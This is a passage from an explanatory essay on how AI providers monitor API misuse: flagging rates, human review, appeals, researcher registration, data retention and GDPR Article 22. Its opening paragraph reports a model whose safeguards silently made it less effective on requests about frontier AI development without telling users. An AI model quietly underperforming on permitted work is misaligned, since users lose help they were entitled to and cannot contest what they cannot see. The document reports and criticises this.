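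Hidden restrictions are worse for innocent users than visible ones, because a user who does not know about a restriction cannot contest it and may spend days looking for a fault in their own software. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its safeguards made the model less effective on requests that seemed to be about developing frontier AI models, without notifying the user. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, describes a "huge outcry" and quotes Anthropic's apology for making the wrong tradeoff. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the API would return a reason.

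Human review is the main safeguard against wrongful bans, but it needs enough staff. The 0.1% rule produces about 10,900 flags. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes about 2,700 hours, or a month's work for 17 people. The 0.01% rule needs about three people for the same period. Redwood Research suggests pausing users who have many requests waiting for an audit, which prevents further harm but also locks out innocent users until the audit is done.

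Several weak checks in a row can justify a ban that no single check would. The 0.01% rule flags 900 abusers and about 1,000 innocents. If an identity check then clears about 90% of the innocents and 20% of the abusers, 720 abusers and 100 innocents remain, a precision of 88%. If reviewers then clear 80% of the remaining innocents and mistakenly clear 5% of the remaining abusers, 684 abusers and 20 innocents are left. Precision is now 97%, enough for a ban at the earlier ratio. Together, the two checks clear about 980 of the innocents, but they also clear 216 of the 900 abusers.

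The gain depends on each check using new information. A reviewer who reads only the repetitive prompts that caused the flag will probably repeat the software's mistake. For example, someone reviewing the courier firm's traffic needs to know that the account belongs to a courier firm.

Some innocent users will still lose their accounts, so the provider needs someone other than the original reviewer to handle appeals. Anthropic asks API customers who believe a filter wrongly blocked a request to contact its support team. An appeal against a ban takes more work, because the reviewer must reconsider the account's whole history and, for a linked group, the evidence that connects the accounts.

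The number of successful appeals is a poor measure of wrongful bans. Suppose a provider bans 10,000 accounts, 500 owners appeal, and the provider reinstates 50. Those 50 are 10% of appeals and 0.5% of bans, but the share of bans that were wrongful could be higher than either figure, because many innocent owners may move to a competitor instead of appealing, and reviewers may reject valid appeals. A better method is to pick bans at random, whether or not the owner appealed, and have reviewers new to the case reconsider them. If they find no mistakes in 300 bans, the wrongful share is probably below 1%.

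To appeal effectively, the owner also needs to know the reason for the decision, but a full explanation that included thresholds would help abusers stay just below them. Anthropic's API partly explains most classifier refusals by naming a category such as "cyber" or "bio", though the category can be empty. For a ban, the provider could name the rule that the principal allegedly broke, give the dates and a few of the requests, and keep the weights secret. An honest evaluation team could respond to those details, and an abuser would learn little from seeing their own requests.

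### Registered access for researchers

Some innocent users can identify themselves before a rule flags them. A safety researcher could register an API key with the provider, describe the planned tests and say when they will run. The people-search firm could do the same for its nightly test.

Registration can also make the rule more precise for everyone else. Suppose that half of the 10,000 innocent users flagged by the 0.1% rule are evaluation teams, labelling firms and researchers who would register. The rule then flags 900 abusers and about 5,000 innocent users, so its precision rises from 8% to 15%, which is enough to justify identity checks for the users it still flags.

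Anthropic already uses verification to decide who gets its less restricted models. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic released it, on 9 November 2026, only to organisations that have passed a scheme such as its Cyber Verification Program. Redwood Research proposes a stricter version for biology, with a passport check, a price perhaps five times higher and human audits. The passport check would make it harder to open a second account after a ban, and the higher price would pay for the audits.

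Verification is easier for a university laboratory than for an independent researcher or a student, who may have no institution to vouch for them. A provider that verifies only organisations will keep flagging these people. It could accept a named sponsor or a sample of earlier work instead, but someone would have to check those too.

Registration should not exempt a principal from monitoring, because someone may steal a registered key or an employee may misuse one. The provider can compare the traffic with the registered plan. Ten thousand requests for private addresses would be normal during the people-search firm's test but alarming from a key registered for mathematics benchmarks.

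### Stored histories and the right to contest a decision

If 1 in 10,000 users misuses a service, 99.99% of the users whose histories the provider stores are innocent. Their requests may mention illnesses, debts or quarrels with an employer. These users have to trust that the provider's staff will not read the requests out of curiosity, that nobody will steal them, and that the provider will not later use them for something else. Users who doubt this may stop asking about the subjects they most need help with.

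Redwood Research accepts that privacy concerns might prevent this kind of monitoring on a provider's main service. It suggests hiding some user information from auditors, but mostly wants providers to make clear that requests to powerful models are not private, much as e-mails to a contractor are not. Telling users this is honest, but all of them would lose privacy because of a few abusers.

Limiting retention answers part of the objection. A provider can delete most texts after a few weeks and keep only running totals and the hashes of confirmed signatures for longer. It can keep full histories longer only for principals whose totals pass a low threshold. If 1% of 10 million principals pass it, the provider keeps long histories for 100,000.

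Anthropic's API stores little data when a classifier blocks a request and another model takes over. For about an hour, it keeps a hash of the conversation's beginning and the name of the model that should continue the conversation, but not the messages. The hash is enough to recognise the same conversation again, but not to decide whether a history shows abuse.

Deleting text also makes misuse harder to detect. If an analyst confirms a new signature in June, the provider cannot search for it in requests deleted in April. An abuser who sends 20 requests a day may stay below the low threshold until the provider has deleted the early requests.

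Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a company relies on a contract or the person's consent to make such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 15 also entitles the person to meaningful information about the logic involved.

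How far Article 22 protects a banned user depends on the case. Losing an account could be significant for a translator who earns a living with it, but probably isn't for somebody who uses it twice a month. The regulation protects people, not companies, so the courier firm would have to rely on its contract. A provider that has a person decide every ban may fall outside Article 22, but probably not if that person approves each flag without looking at it.

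Deleting a user's request history can make it harder for them to appeal a ban. A user who wants to show that 3,000 suspicious requests were a software test needs those requests to still exist when the appeal begins. The provider should therefore keep the evidence behind a ban until the appeal period ends, give the user a copy, and delete unrelated history on the normal schedule.
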